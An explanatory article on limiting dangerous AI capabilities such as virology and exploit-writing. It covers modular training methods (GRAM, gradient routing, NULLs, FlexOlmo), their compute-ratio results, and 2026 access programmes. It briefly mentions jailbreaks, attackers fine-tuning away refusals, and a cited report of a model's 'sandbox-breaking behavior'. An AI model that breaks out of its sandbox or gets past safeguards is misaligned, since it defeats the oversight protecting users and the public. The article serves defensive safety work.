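# Restricting sensitive AI capabilities with separately gated model modules, and how to test the restriction

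## Why restrict one capability instead of a whole model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses the same set of learned numbers to answer every user, but its users need different things. A vetted biosecurity laboratory that develops vaccines may need a model that knows advanced virology. The general public has little use for that knowledge, and a malicious user could do great harm with it. Separately gated modules are a proposed way to serve both the laboratory and the public from a single model. The developer trains the model so that sensitive knowledge collects in a removable part of the network, called the restricted module. The rest, called the shared model, serves everyone. A gate outside the prompt (the text a user sends) controls whether the restricted module is used for a request. The method is still at the research stage. Its usefulness depends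 mostly on how much of the capability the shared model retains when the module is off, which researchers have so far tested only in small experiments.

### Dual use and least privilege

Virology is a dual-use field. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Defensive and harmful uses overlap even more in cybersecurity. The security company Escape gives the example of a defender who asks a model to find a broken access check and prove that it is exploitable, a request that also describes an attack.

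A developer therefore has to restrict such knowledge by user and purpose, because the knowledge itself cannot be divided into good and bad. The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Under that rule, the vaccine laboratory would get virology without exploit-writing, a network-security team would get exploit-writing without virology, and the public would get neither. Each combination is a capability profile, the set of capabilities that a given deployment should have.

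Companies and the US government have repeatedly restricted entire models over one capability, so people who wanted them for accounting or translation had to wait because of what the models could do to software. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, the version meant for general use, stayed offline. The same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. Google took a milder course that autumn. It withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public on 30 September (AFP in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to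 new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), then announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

Withholding a capability from everyone also hurts defenders. Attackers can use openly released models that trail the frontier, steal a stronger one or build their own, while hospitals and software maintainers who follow the rules go without. Differential access is the policy of shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Low-risk capabilities can be openly released and promoted, riskier ones call for verified users and monitoring, and the most dangerous go only to a few chosen defenders. Choosing them is difficult because the organisations that most need protection often lack the staff to run such tools safely. A developer can partly address this by favouring suppliers whose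 repairs protect many others. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives chosen organisations access to its Mythos models, began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June 2026 Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare enterprises, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

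### Where a restriction can sit

Account restrictions control who may use which model, but they don't change the model itself. Anyone who steals an approved login has access to the full capability, as does an approved user who turns malicious or a thief who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

A behaviour restriction controls which requests get a useful answer but leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may still find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the company's own safeguards. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train away the refusals. This kind of restriction also affects ordinary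 users, because a classifier strict enough to stop a clever attacker also blocks harmless questions.

A parameter restriction changes what the model has learned. If no text on advanced virology has influenced the public model's weights, no wording of a request can retrieve that text from them. An attacker has to work out the missing knowledge from the model's general knowledge of biology, train the model on virology papers, or connect it to a search engine or a second model. If the developer keeps the knowledge in a removable module, the attacker can also attack the module or its gate.

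Other safeguards are still needed when the parameters are restricted. Someone must verify that the vaccine laboratory is what it claims to be. An approved virologist may also ask for something that no one should have, and because the module is already on, only refusals and classifiers can prevent the model from providing it.

### Access programmes in 2026

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered a widely available model and a less restricted version for approved users.

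| Developer and field | Widely available | Less restricted | Who gets the less restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved life-science organisations |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with its advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers |
| Anthropic, both fields | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations verified for cybersecurity or life sciences |
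| Google, cybersecurity | Gemini 4 Argon | Argon with looser cyber limits | Vetted members of the Fairwind Program |

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model series for life-science research, on 16 April 2026 for enterprise customers in the United States, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. OpenAI's terms require legitimate research with a clear public benefit, governance that can prevent misuse, and access for approved users only, in a secure environment (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI has since added other routes to access. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme that sponsors developers of biodefence tools and admits selected government partners. *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories on 15 October.

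OpenAI documented the current version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it runs on the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or further tuning. The two differ in how much they are allowed to answer and who can use them. In OpenAI's own measurements on a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, counting each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts. Because the weights are identical, the public model, Astra, contains the same biological knowledge as the restricted one, so the 15-point gap in correct answers cannot come from a difference in learning. Refusals presumably account for most of it.

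Anthropic's arrangement has the same structure. In early June, CyberScoop reported the company's position that it would not release Mythos-class models to the general public because it lacked adequate safeguards. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it now considered sufficient. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers in Fable's place when a query touches on certain topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, repeats this for the current versions. Organisations apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity programme has had three tiers of access since 6 October, when Anthropic published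 *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Much of Anthropic's work since the launch has gone into blocking fewer requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outsiders can do little to check such a claim in biology. Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand told The Irish Times that nobody can run the full test, because it would mean someone building a bioweapon.

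In cybersecurity, where testing is easier, one of Anthropic's own results suggests how much capability a public model has behind its safeguards. Its engineers had models search for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security. Some of these flaws may have been in both models' training data, so the scores probably overstate what either would find in new code. The scores are still close enough to suggest that the public model has most of Mythos 5.2's ability in this field, and that its safeguards only restrict how it behaves.

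OpenAI treats Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its risk framework. On 1 September it announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The company acknowledged that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own weaknesses, and that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Escape says it belongs to. According to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, can find and exploit security flaws.

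Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to its Fairwind Program, a group of governments and trusted partners, and then to developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that vetted specialists still get a version with looser cyber limits through Fairwind. For everyone else, Google relies on refusals and on three layers of real-time protection, which Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes. Google analyses each request in the context of its conversation, runs internal components that look for harmful inputs disguised as harmless ones, and monitors the model's reasoning so that it can stop the conversation if it detects a problem.

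All of these are account and behaviour restrictions. None of the three companies has announced a product with a removable module. Anthropic helped develop GRAM, an experimental method for training such modules, but has not applied it to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### The parts of a model

To see what a removable module would be, a reader needs a little of the machinery. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its training consists of predicting the next token in a great mass of text. The training loss measures how badly it does. For a text of T tokens the loss is

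L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds 0.69. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower it. A model that has learned virology has a lower loss on virology papers than one that has not, so researchers often use the loss on a subject as a rough gauge of knowledge. It is only rough, since good prediction of papers is not the same as useful help in a laboratory.

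Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, a vector, for every token and passes on a revised one. It has two main parts. Attention lets the vector of one token take in information from the tokens before it: in "the virus entered the cell because it", attention can connect "it" with "virus". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each vector by itself. In the simplest form, its output for a vector h is a sum over its n neurons:

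MLP(h) = a₁(h)·v₁ + a₂(h)·v₂ + … + aₙ(h)·vₙ

Each neuron computes one number, a(h), based on how well its input h matches a pattern the neuron has learned, and adds its own fixed vector v, multiplied by a(h), to the block's output. Because the output is a sum, a developer can add or remove groups of neurons and still compute the rest. Removing a module means dropping its terms in every layer. The shared neurons keep their weights, but those in later layers receive somewhat different inputs, so the developer has to test how well they still work.

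Some models replace the single MLP block with several parallel ones, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, which saves computation. The router learns how to choose during training, and its choices don't depend on who is using the model, so it is not an access gate.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, for instance to teach it a specialism or make it refuse certain requests. Attackers can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights. One form of fine-tuning that takes less compute leaves the original weights frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. In LoRA, the common type, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a large weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16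 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An operator can attach or remove the adapter without changing W.

### One filtered model for each group of users

Data filtering is the cleanest parameter restriction, and it needs none of these removable parts. The developer leaves sensitive text out of the training data, so the model never learns from it. The public would get a model trained without advanced virology, and the vaccine laboratory would get a second model trained with it. Someone who jailbroke the public model or stole its weights would find no advanced virology stored in it. Filtering is imperfect, because labels miss some sensitive text and a capable model may infer part of what the developer left out, but it has no gate that could fail and switch the knowledge back on.

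Anthropic notes that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Each additional set therefore requires another training run, and Anthropic considers even a second run prohibitively expensive for the largest models. If each of n sensitive fields can be turned on or off independently, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which means 16 for four fields and 1,024 for ten.

A developer could train fewer models. Two models, one trained with all the sensitive fields filtered out and one trained on unfiltered data, would take only one extra training run, but a virology laboratory would also get the ability to write exploits, which is the kind of excess access that least privilege is meant to prevent. One public model plus one for each field would take five runs for four fields, and no model would suit a team that needed two of them. Separately trained models also differ in more than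 the filtered subject, so each would need its own refusal training and safety tests, as well as its own servers, however few laboratories used it.

Removable modules are meant to provide all 16 profiles with roughly the compute of one training run. Adding a fifth field would require one more module in that run, whereas filtering would require training 16 more models.

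## Training restricted knowledge into its own module

Ordinary training adjusts nearly all of a model's weights after every batch of text, so what a model learns from virology papers ends up in the same weights as its grammar and general biology. Nobody can remove the virology afterwards by deleting one part of the network. A developer who wants a removable module has to control from the start which text updates which weights.

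### From separate experts to routed gradients

In 2021, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues introduced DEMix layers, an early approach that gives each domain of text its own MLP blocks. Each layer contains equally sized experts, one per domain, and the text's domain label determines which expert runs. Of the experts, only the medical one would train on medical text, so deleting it would leave something close to a model trained without medical text. The domains share attention weights but no MLP, so each expert has to learn the basic language skills an MLP contributes from its own domain's text. An expert for a rare subject has too little text for that. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a DEMix model on children's stories, with separate experts for four rare topics. It performed far worse than an ordinary model on every group of topics.

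Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a looser arrangement. Every part of the network can run on every text, and the training program restricts only which parts learn from it. Suppose one part produces the output a. The program replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result equals a whether m is 1 or 0, so the model's prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the weights behind a learn from the text as usual, and with m = 0 they learn nothing from it. The developer picks m for each piece of text according to its label.

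Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single position in the vectors of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed none of them. They call this effect absorption. It may occur because a region of the network that has specialised in a subject also lowers the error on related text, leaving little error for the other weights to learn from.

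In their largest experiment, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. They then fine-tuned the model further, which Jacob G-W, one of the authors, described in *All of Jacob G-W's Comments + Replies* as a step to restore coherence. A provider that switches modules on and off between requests has no time to fine-tune after each switch, so the shared model has to work in every configuration without further training.

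### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, was designed to meet that requirement. Most of the authors work at the company AE Studio, Anthropic's partner in the project. It has one module per sensitive domain, as DEMix does, but every layer also keeps a full-sized MLP that runs on all text. This core MLP belongs to the shared model, along with the attention weights and everything else outside the modules. The output of the MLP part of a layer is

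h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core MLP, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP has no switch. The modules are simply extra neurons in each MLP block. The restricted module for virology consists of its small MLPs in all the layers together. In an 800-million-parameter model, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. Over 24 layers that gives each module 49.2 million weights.

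GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label of each batch determines which modules run and which weights learn:

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with probability 1 − p_cr | Shared model | Shared model |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Shared model and one module chosen at random | Both |
| Virology, with probability p_as | Shared model and virology module | Both |
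| Virology, with probability 1 − p_as | Shared model and virology module | Virology module only |

The shared model always processes virology text, so the module can build on its knowledge of grammar and general biology and needs to learn only what the shared model doesn't know. A small module can therefore succeed, whereas a DEMix expert has to start from almost nothing.

The developer chooses three settings. The first, p_as (auxiliary spread), is the share of sensitive batches that also update the shared weights. The second, p_cr (core robustness), is the share of general batches on which a randomly chosen module also runs, which trains the model to work with modules on or off. The third, p_af (auxiliary factor), controls how often the training program draws on a sensitive dataset. A value of 3 triples the usual rate, and the program then uses less general text to keep total compute the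 same.

In GRAM's main experiments, p_as was 0.3 or 0.5, so about 30% or 50% of the sensitive batches updated the shared weights, although short summaries of the method describe those weights as frozen while a module learns. A shared model trained this way has learned directly from virology papers, unlike a model trained on filtered data, and only experiments can show whether the two behave alike.

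### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train a reference model, an ordinary transformer of the same size, on all the data. For a model M and a dataset D, the compute ratio is

CR(M, D) = s(loss of M on D) / s(final loss of the reference on D)

where s(ℓ) is the training step at which the reference reached the loss ℓ on that dataset. To find s, they measure the reference about 100 times during its training and fit the curve L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α) to the results. Solving for the step gives s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

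As an invented example, suppose A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and the reference trains for 100,000 steps. Its final loss on virology is 10 × 100,000^(−0.1), or about 3.16. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.39, the reference reached that loss at step (10/3.39)^10, or about 49,900, so the compute ratio is 0.50.

The two losses in the example differ by only 7%. The reference typically gives the correct next token a probability of 4.2%, and the GRAM model gives it 3.4%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to half of the training compute. A ratio of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the model has lost half of its virology knowledge. The ratio can exceed 1 if a model predicts a subject better than the reference does.

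All of GRAM's main results are based on next-token loss, which Roland and colleagues acknowledge may be an incomplete measure. They did not test whether a model with its module off could answer a virologist's questions or plan an experiment.

### Switching off a story topic

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) stood in for sensitive domains, and the other 44 served as general text. Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model of 26 million parameters with p_as at 0.3 and p_cr at 0.5. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. They also trained a DEMix model, and LoRA adapters on top of a frozen model trained only on the general stories. Each figure below averages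 three training runs.

| Method | General stories | Topics left on | Topics switched off or filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

On all three measures, a single GRAM model came within 0.02 of the filtered models. The last column shows that a filtered model that had never trained on alien encounters or the other missing topics still predicted them as well as the reference did 78% of the way through its training. Most of what a model needs to predict such a story is ordinary English and the conventions of children's fiction, which the other 44 topics teach just as well. Turning a module off therefore brings the model close to one that never learned the topic but can still predict stories about it reasonably well. DEMix has by far the lowest figure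 in that column only because it predicts every kind of story poorly.

In one sample, a story begins with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. GRAM continued it with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny silver robots working in the fields when the module was off. The second continuation is still coherent and explains the whirring, using the closest concept still available to the model.

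Roland and colleagues then varied the settings on the same stories. When they set p_as to 0, which freezes the shared weights on every sensitive batch, the ratio for switched-off topics was 0.69. When all sensitive batches updated the shared weights, it was 0.89. The stricter setting also lowered the ratio for topics left on, to 0.88 instead of 1.04, and for general stories, to 0.90 instead of 0.97. Part of the apparent gain in removal at p_as = 0 may therefore come from a shared model that is weaker overall.

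The results for p_cr show why GRAM needs to turn on random modules for some general text during training. At p_cr = 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, presumably because the modules had never trained on general stories and added noise to them. At p_cr = 1, a module had run on every general batch, so the shared model had come to depend on having one on, and the score with all modules off fell to 0.79. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the model scored about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

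The method also worked with more modules. Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping restricted text at 20% of the data. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and performance on topics left on stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. The ratio for switched-off topics rose modestly within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, so the separation weakened a little as each module got less text.

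### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment included research papers, which are harder to sort by topic than children's stories. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text (educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers). They added about 40 million tokens for each of four restricted domains, each roughly 0.25% of the data. The virology papers came from the biomedical archive Europe PMC, the cybersecurity papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the nuclear physics papers from arXiv and a research archive of the US Department of Energy. The fourth domain was code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary arXiv papers, processed in the same way as the restricted ones. Without them, a model with its modules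 off might have scored badly just because it had never been trained on the format of a scientific paper.

This experiment used p_as = 0.5 and p_cr = 0.2. Training also sampled the Lisp code four times as often as usual and the other restricted domains three times as often. Averaged over five profiles, GRAM again came close to the filtered models on general text, on the domains left on and on the domains switched off. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. Removing modules also resisted limited malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

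On the stories, a switched-off topic still scored 0.77. An earlier conference abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describing a version of the method then called GR-MoE, reports 30% compute efficiency for removed capabilities on real data. That is a much larger drop, and it fits the kind of text involved, since a paper on how herpes viruses lie dormant contains many words that training on general text does little to help a model predict. Roland and colleagues examined a sentence on this subject token by token and found that turning the module off hardly affected the prediction of ordinary words but raised the loss on "latency", "expression" and "viral". They chose the sentence as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

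A module can be partly on. In a further test, researchers multiplied a module's output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t rose, performance in the module's domain climbed steadily from its switched-off level to about that of the reference, while general performance stayed flat. A provider could use this to grant partial access. For the public, though, a gate has to set t to exactly zero, because a module that is even slightly on supplies some of its capability.

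None of these models was trained beyond the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. Companies turn such a model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good answers, called instruction tuning, and on human feedback, which also teaches it to refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If developers trained the shared weights on expert answers about virology, that knowledge would return to the part of the model that everyone uses. To prevent this, they would have to label and route the new training data too, and nobody has yet published a way to instruction-tune a GRAM model.

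### LoRA adapters on a filtered base

A developer could also build the modules in two stages. The developer first trains a base model on data with all the restricted domains filtered out, then freezes it and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each domain on that domain's text mixed with some general text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module, and its training compute counted toward the same fixed budget.

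The adapters did about as well as GRAM. Both came close to data filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains, although the conference abstract had claimed that GR-MoE preserved capabilities better than LoRA. For a developer with accurate labels, the two-stage method is also easier to justify, because the base never learns from labelled virology text and removing the adapter restores exactly the filtered model. In GRAM, half of the virology batches had changed the shared weights.

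Roland and colleagues warn that the experiment favored LoRA, because low-rank adapters have limited capacity and the training data was only 40 million tokens, used for a single pass. Adapters might do worse if trained on a large specialist literature over many passes. They also tested GRAM with adapters instead of small MLPs, and the two-stage method with MLPs instead of adapters, both at 100 million parameters. The type of module made little difference, and the results depended on whether the modules were trained alongside the shared model or after it.

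GRAM did better in two tests. One had half of the data labels missing, and the other switched on several modules at once.

### Combining modules

Four modules yield all 16 capability profiles only if they work together. This was far from certain, because GRAM's training never turned on more than one module at a time. Each module learned to correct the output of the shared model alone, so four corrections at once might have interfered with each other.

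In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM predicted virology papers as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. The LoRA adapters got worse in every category when Roland and colleagues added all four together. One possible reason is that GRAM's modules spend some of their training on general batches, where they learn not to interfere, but Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. They describe this result and the one with missing labels as findings from isolated experiments that may not hold in general.

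The comparison covers profiles with one module on and with all four on, but includes no separate figures for the ten profiles with two or three on. It also measures each domain by itself. Low loss on virology papers and on security papers doesn't guarantee that the model can use both kinds of knowledge in the same task, which a biosecurity team protecting laboratory software might need.

Most of the savings come from combining modules. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five profiles in the main comparison, whereas GRAM can provide all sixteen combinations of its four modules from one run with the same compute as the reference. Each module makes every MLP block 10% wider while it is on, and Roland and colleagues shortened the training slightly to offset the extra computation. Together, the four modules add about 197 million weights, roughly a quarter of the size of the original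 model. The operator has to store these weights but doesn't have to run them when the modules are off. The two-stage method takes about the same resources to serve, while five filtered models take five times the storage of one.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A method that works at 800 million parameters may fail in a much larger model, which can infer more from its training data. Roland and colleagues therefore trained GRAM at seven sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and 2 and 5 billion. They increased the training data in proportion, from about 1 billion general tokens for the smallest model to 99 billion for the largest, and kept the restricted domains at 1% of that. At each size they kept virology, removed the other three domains, and compared GRAM with both a filtered model and LoRA on a filtered base.

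General performance stayed close to the reference at every size. The compute ratio on the removed domains fell as the models grew, similarly for all three methods. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models spend most of their training learning how language works, which general text teaches equally well. Large models have already learned that, so more of their progress on security papers comes from knowledge found only in those papers. The larger the model, the more of what the reference learns is missed by training without them.

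*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar trend across models spanning two orders of magnitude in compute. Filtering became more effective, relative to an unfiltered model, as compute grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual tokens reduced compute efficiency on the removed domain by a factor of 7,000. These experiments used a different dataset and a finer filter, so they don't predict GRAM's ratios, but they make the direction of the trend more credible.

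Larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even when the ratio falls, as Roland and colleagues note in their blog post. The ratio compares each model with a reference of its own size, and the reference also improves with size. Suppose that a small reference ends with a loss of 3.60 on security papers and its GRAM counterpart, with the module off, ends at 3.70. A large reference ends at 2.60 and its counterpart at 2.90. The gap has tripled from 0.10 to 0.30, but the large model with its module off still predicts security papers far better than the small reference that trained on them.

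The risk of misuse depends on the absolute capability of the shared model available to the public, regardless of how much better the restricted version is. If a fixed amount of virology knowledge is enough to help someone cause harm, a large enough shared model might reach that level from general biology alone, even as its compute ratio keeps falling. A developer who wants to rule this out has to test the shared model directly on dangerous tasks.

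The evidence is also weaker at the two largest sizes. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at the smaller sizes, but only one at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion, so chance could explain some of the results there. At 5 billion, GRAM's performance on virology, the domain left on, jumped above the trend.

They trace the jump to a change in their training program. The program splits each large batch of data into small pieces and adds up their gradients before adjusting the weights. In the GRAM runs below 5 billion parameters, gradients from general text diluted each module's gradients, so the researchers drew on the restricted data three or four times as often to compensate. For the 5-billion run, they switched to a program that kept the gradients separate but didn't lower the rate, so the virology module learned more than they had intended. A check at 200 million parameters,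 also a single run, supports the explanation. With p_af at 1, separating the gradients raised the ratio for retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio for removed domains barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69.

The anomaly provides little evidence about removal, but because of it, no clean retention result exists above 2 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues have not shown that the trends continue in frontier models, and they warn that developers may not want the added complexity in a production system. Developers would have to train a frontier model with GRAM from the first step, and they might not notice a mistake in p_as or p_af until an expensive run had ended.

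### A module for every source

GRAM needs a short list of domains, chosen before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a related method, developed at the same time, for removing a single document after a copyright or privacy complaint. Its models, called NULLs, also combine neurons that are always on with neurons that run only for certain text. But one NULL treats each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source that can be turned off.

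Six million separate modules would be far too many to store, so the articles share a pool of neurons called sinks. Each layer of this one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. An article's title seeds a random-number generator, which picks the same 100 sinks per layer every time the article appears. When the model trains on the article, it uses and updates the shared neurons and those sinks. Two articles share an average of only 1.25 sinks per layer.

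NULLs never stop gradients from reaching the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues instead rely on competition between the shared neurons and the sinks to separate the knowledge. A fact that appears in one article updates both the shared neurons and that article's sinks, but every other article keeps overwriting the shared neurons, while few of them update those sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the shared neurons because training constantly reinforces it there.

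To test this, the researchers turned off one article's sinks, turned on those of the most similar article, and asked the model to fill in missing facts. The model lost facts that appeared only in the first article but kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without that article. It averaged 0.560 on four general benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

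The same behaviour would be a drawback for restricting virology, because a dangerous fact that recurs in a thousand papers would count as shared knowledge and remain after any one paper's sinks were turned off. A developer would have to treat the whole field as one source. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar in a second model, with the seven Harry Potter books as one source and 5,000 clusters of web text as the others. With the Harry Potter sinks off, the model continued the opening words of the first novel with text about a city council meeting, and its loss on the series matched that of a model trained without the books.

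Large-scale deletion is also harder than in GRAM, where each module has its own neurons. In the Wikipedia model, each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and permanently zeroing one article's sinks removes 1.25% of the pool. If a developer deleted 100 unrelated articles one by one, about 72% of the pool would be gone, along with most of the knowledge in the other six million articles. The developer can avoid this by leaving the weights in place and having the model never select those sinks, but then the knowledge remains in the file, and anyone who steals the weights can select the sinks that hold it.

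Ghosal and colleagues tested no models much larger than one billion parameters, and they leave open how to instruction-tune a NULLs model without undoing the separation. Like GRAM, their method depends on decisions made before training. If a developer needs to remove something that doesn't match one of the original sources, neither method provides a way to switch it off.

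## Adding a module later, or unlocking one with a key

It is too late to use GRAM or NULLs on a finished model, but a developer can still put new knowledge into a separate module and leave that module out for most users. This restricts only what the module adds, because anything the model learned earlier stays in the weights that all users share.

These designs rely on a secret that unauthorised users lack. The developer can keep the module's weights on its own servers, or train the model to unlock the capability only when the prompt contains a password. It can also release all the weights but withhold a key that rearranges some of them. The attacks someone can try without the secret depend on where it is kept.

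### Withheld weights

Hospitals and financial firms own text that could improve a language model, but privacy law often prevents them from sharing it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues) describes how each owner can train an expert on its own premises and share only the weights.

All the owners start from the same public model, trained on general web text. Each owner builds a mixture-of-experts model with two experts, both copied from the public model's MLP blocks. The owner trains one copy on their own data and keeps the other copy and the attention weights frozen. Because every new expert learns to work with the same frozen copy, experts from different owners can later run in one model even though they never trained together. When the researchers trained experts without the frozen copy, the experts diverged too much to combine easily.

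Each owner also trains a vector rᵢ that describes the kind of text its expert suits. For a token with vector x, the model prefers expert i to the public one when

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x

where r_pub is the public expert's vector and bᵢ is a negative number that makes the new expert less likely to win a close contest. Stacking these vectors gives the router of the combined model. To exclude an expert, the operator deletes its vector, and the model can no longer choose it.

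Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven datasets, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, which stood in for closed collections. Their largest model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion ran for each token. Averaged over 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by 41% in relative terms and on earlier ways of merging models by 10.1%. It also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same compute.

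These figures measure what the experts add, but a developer restricting virology would need to know how well the model does on virology without the virology expert. That depends on the public data. Deleting an expert guarantees that its owner's documents no longer affect the output, but the model may have learned much of the same subject from public web pages. Each expert is also a full-sized copy of the public MLP blocks, while a GRAM module is a tenth of that size.

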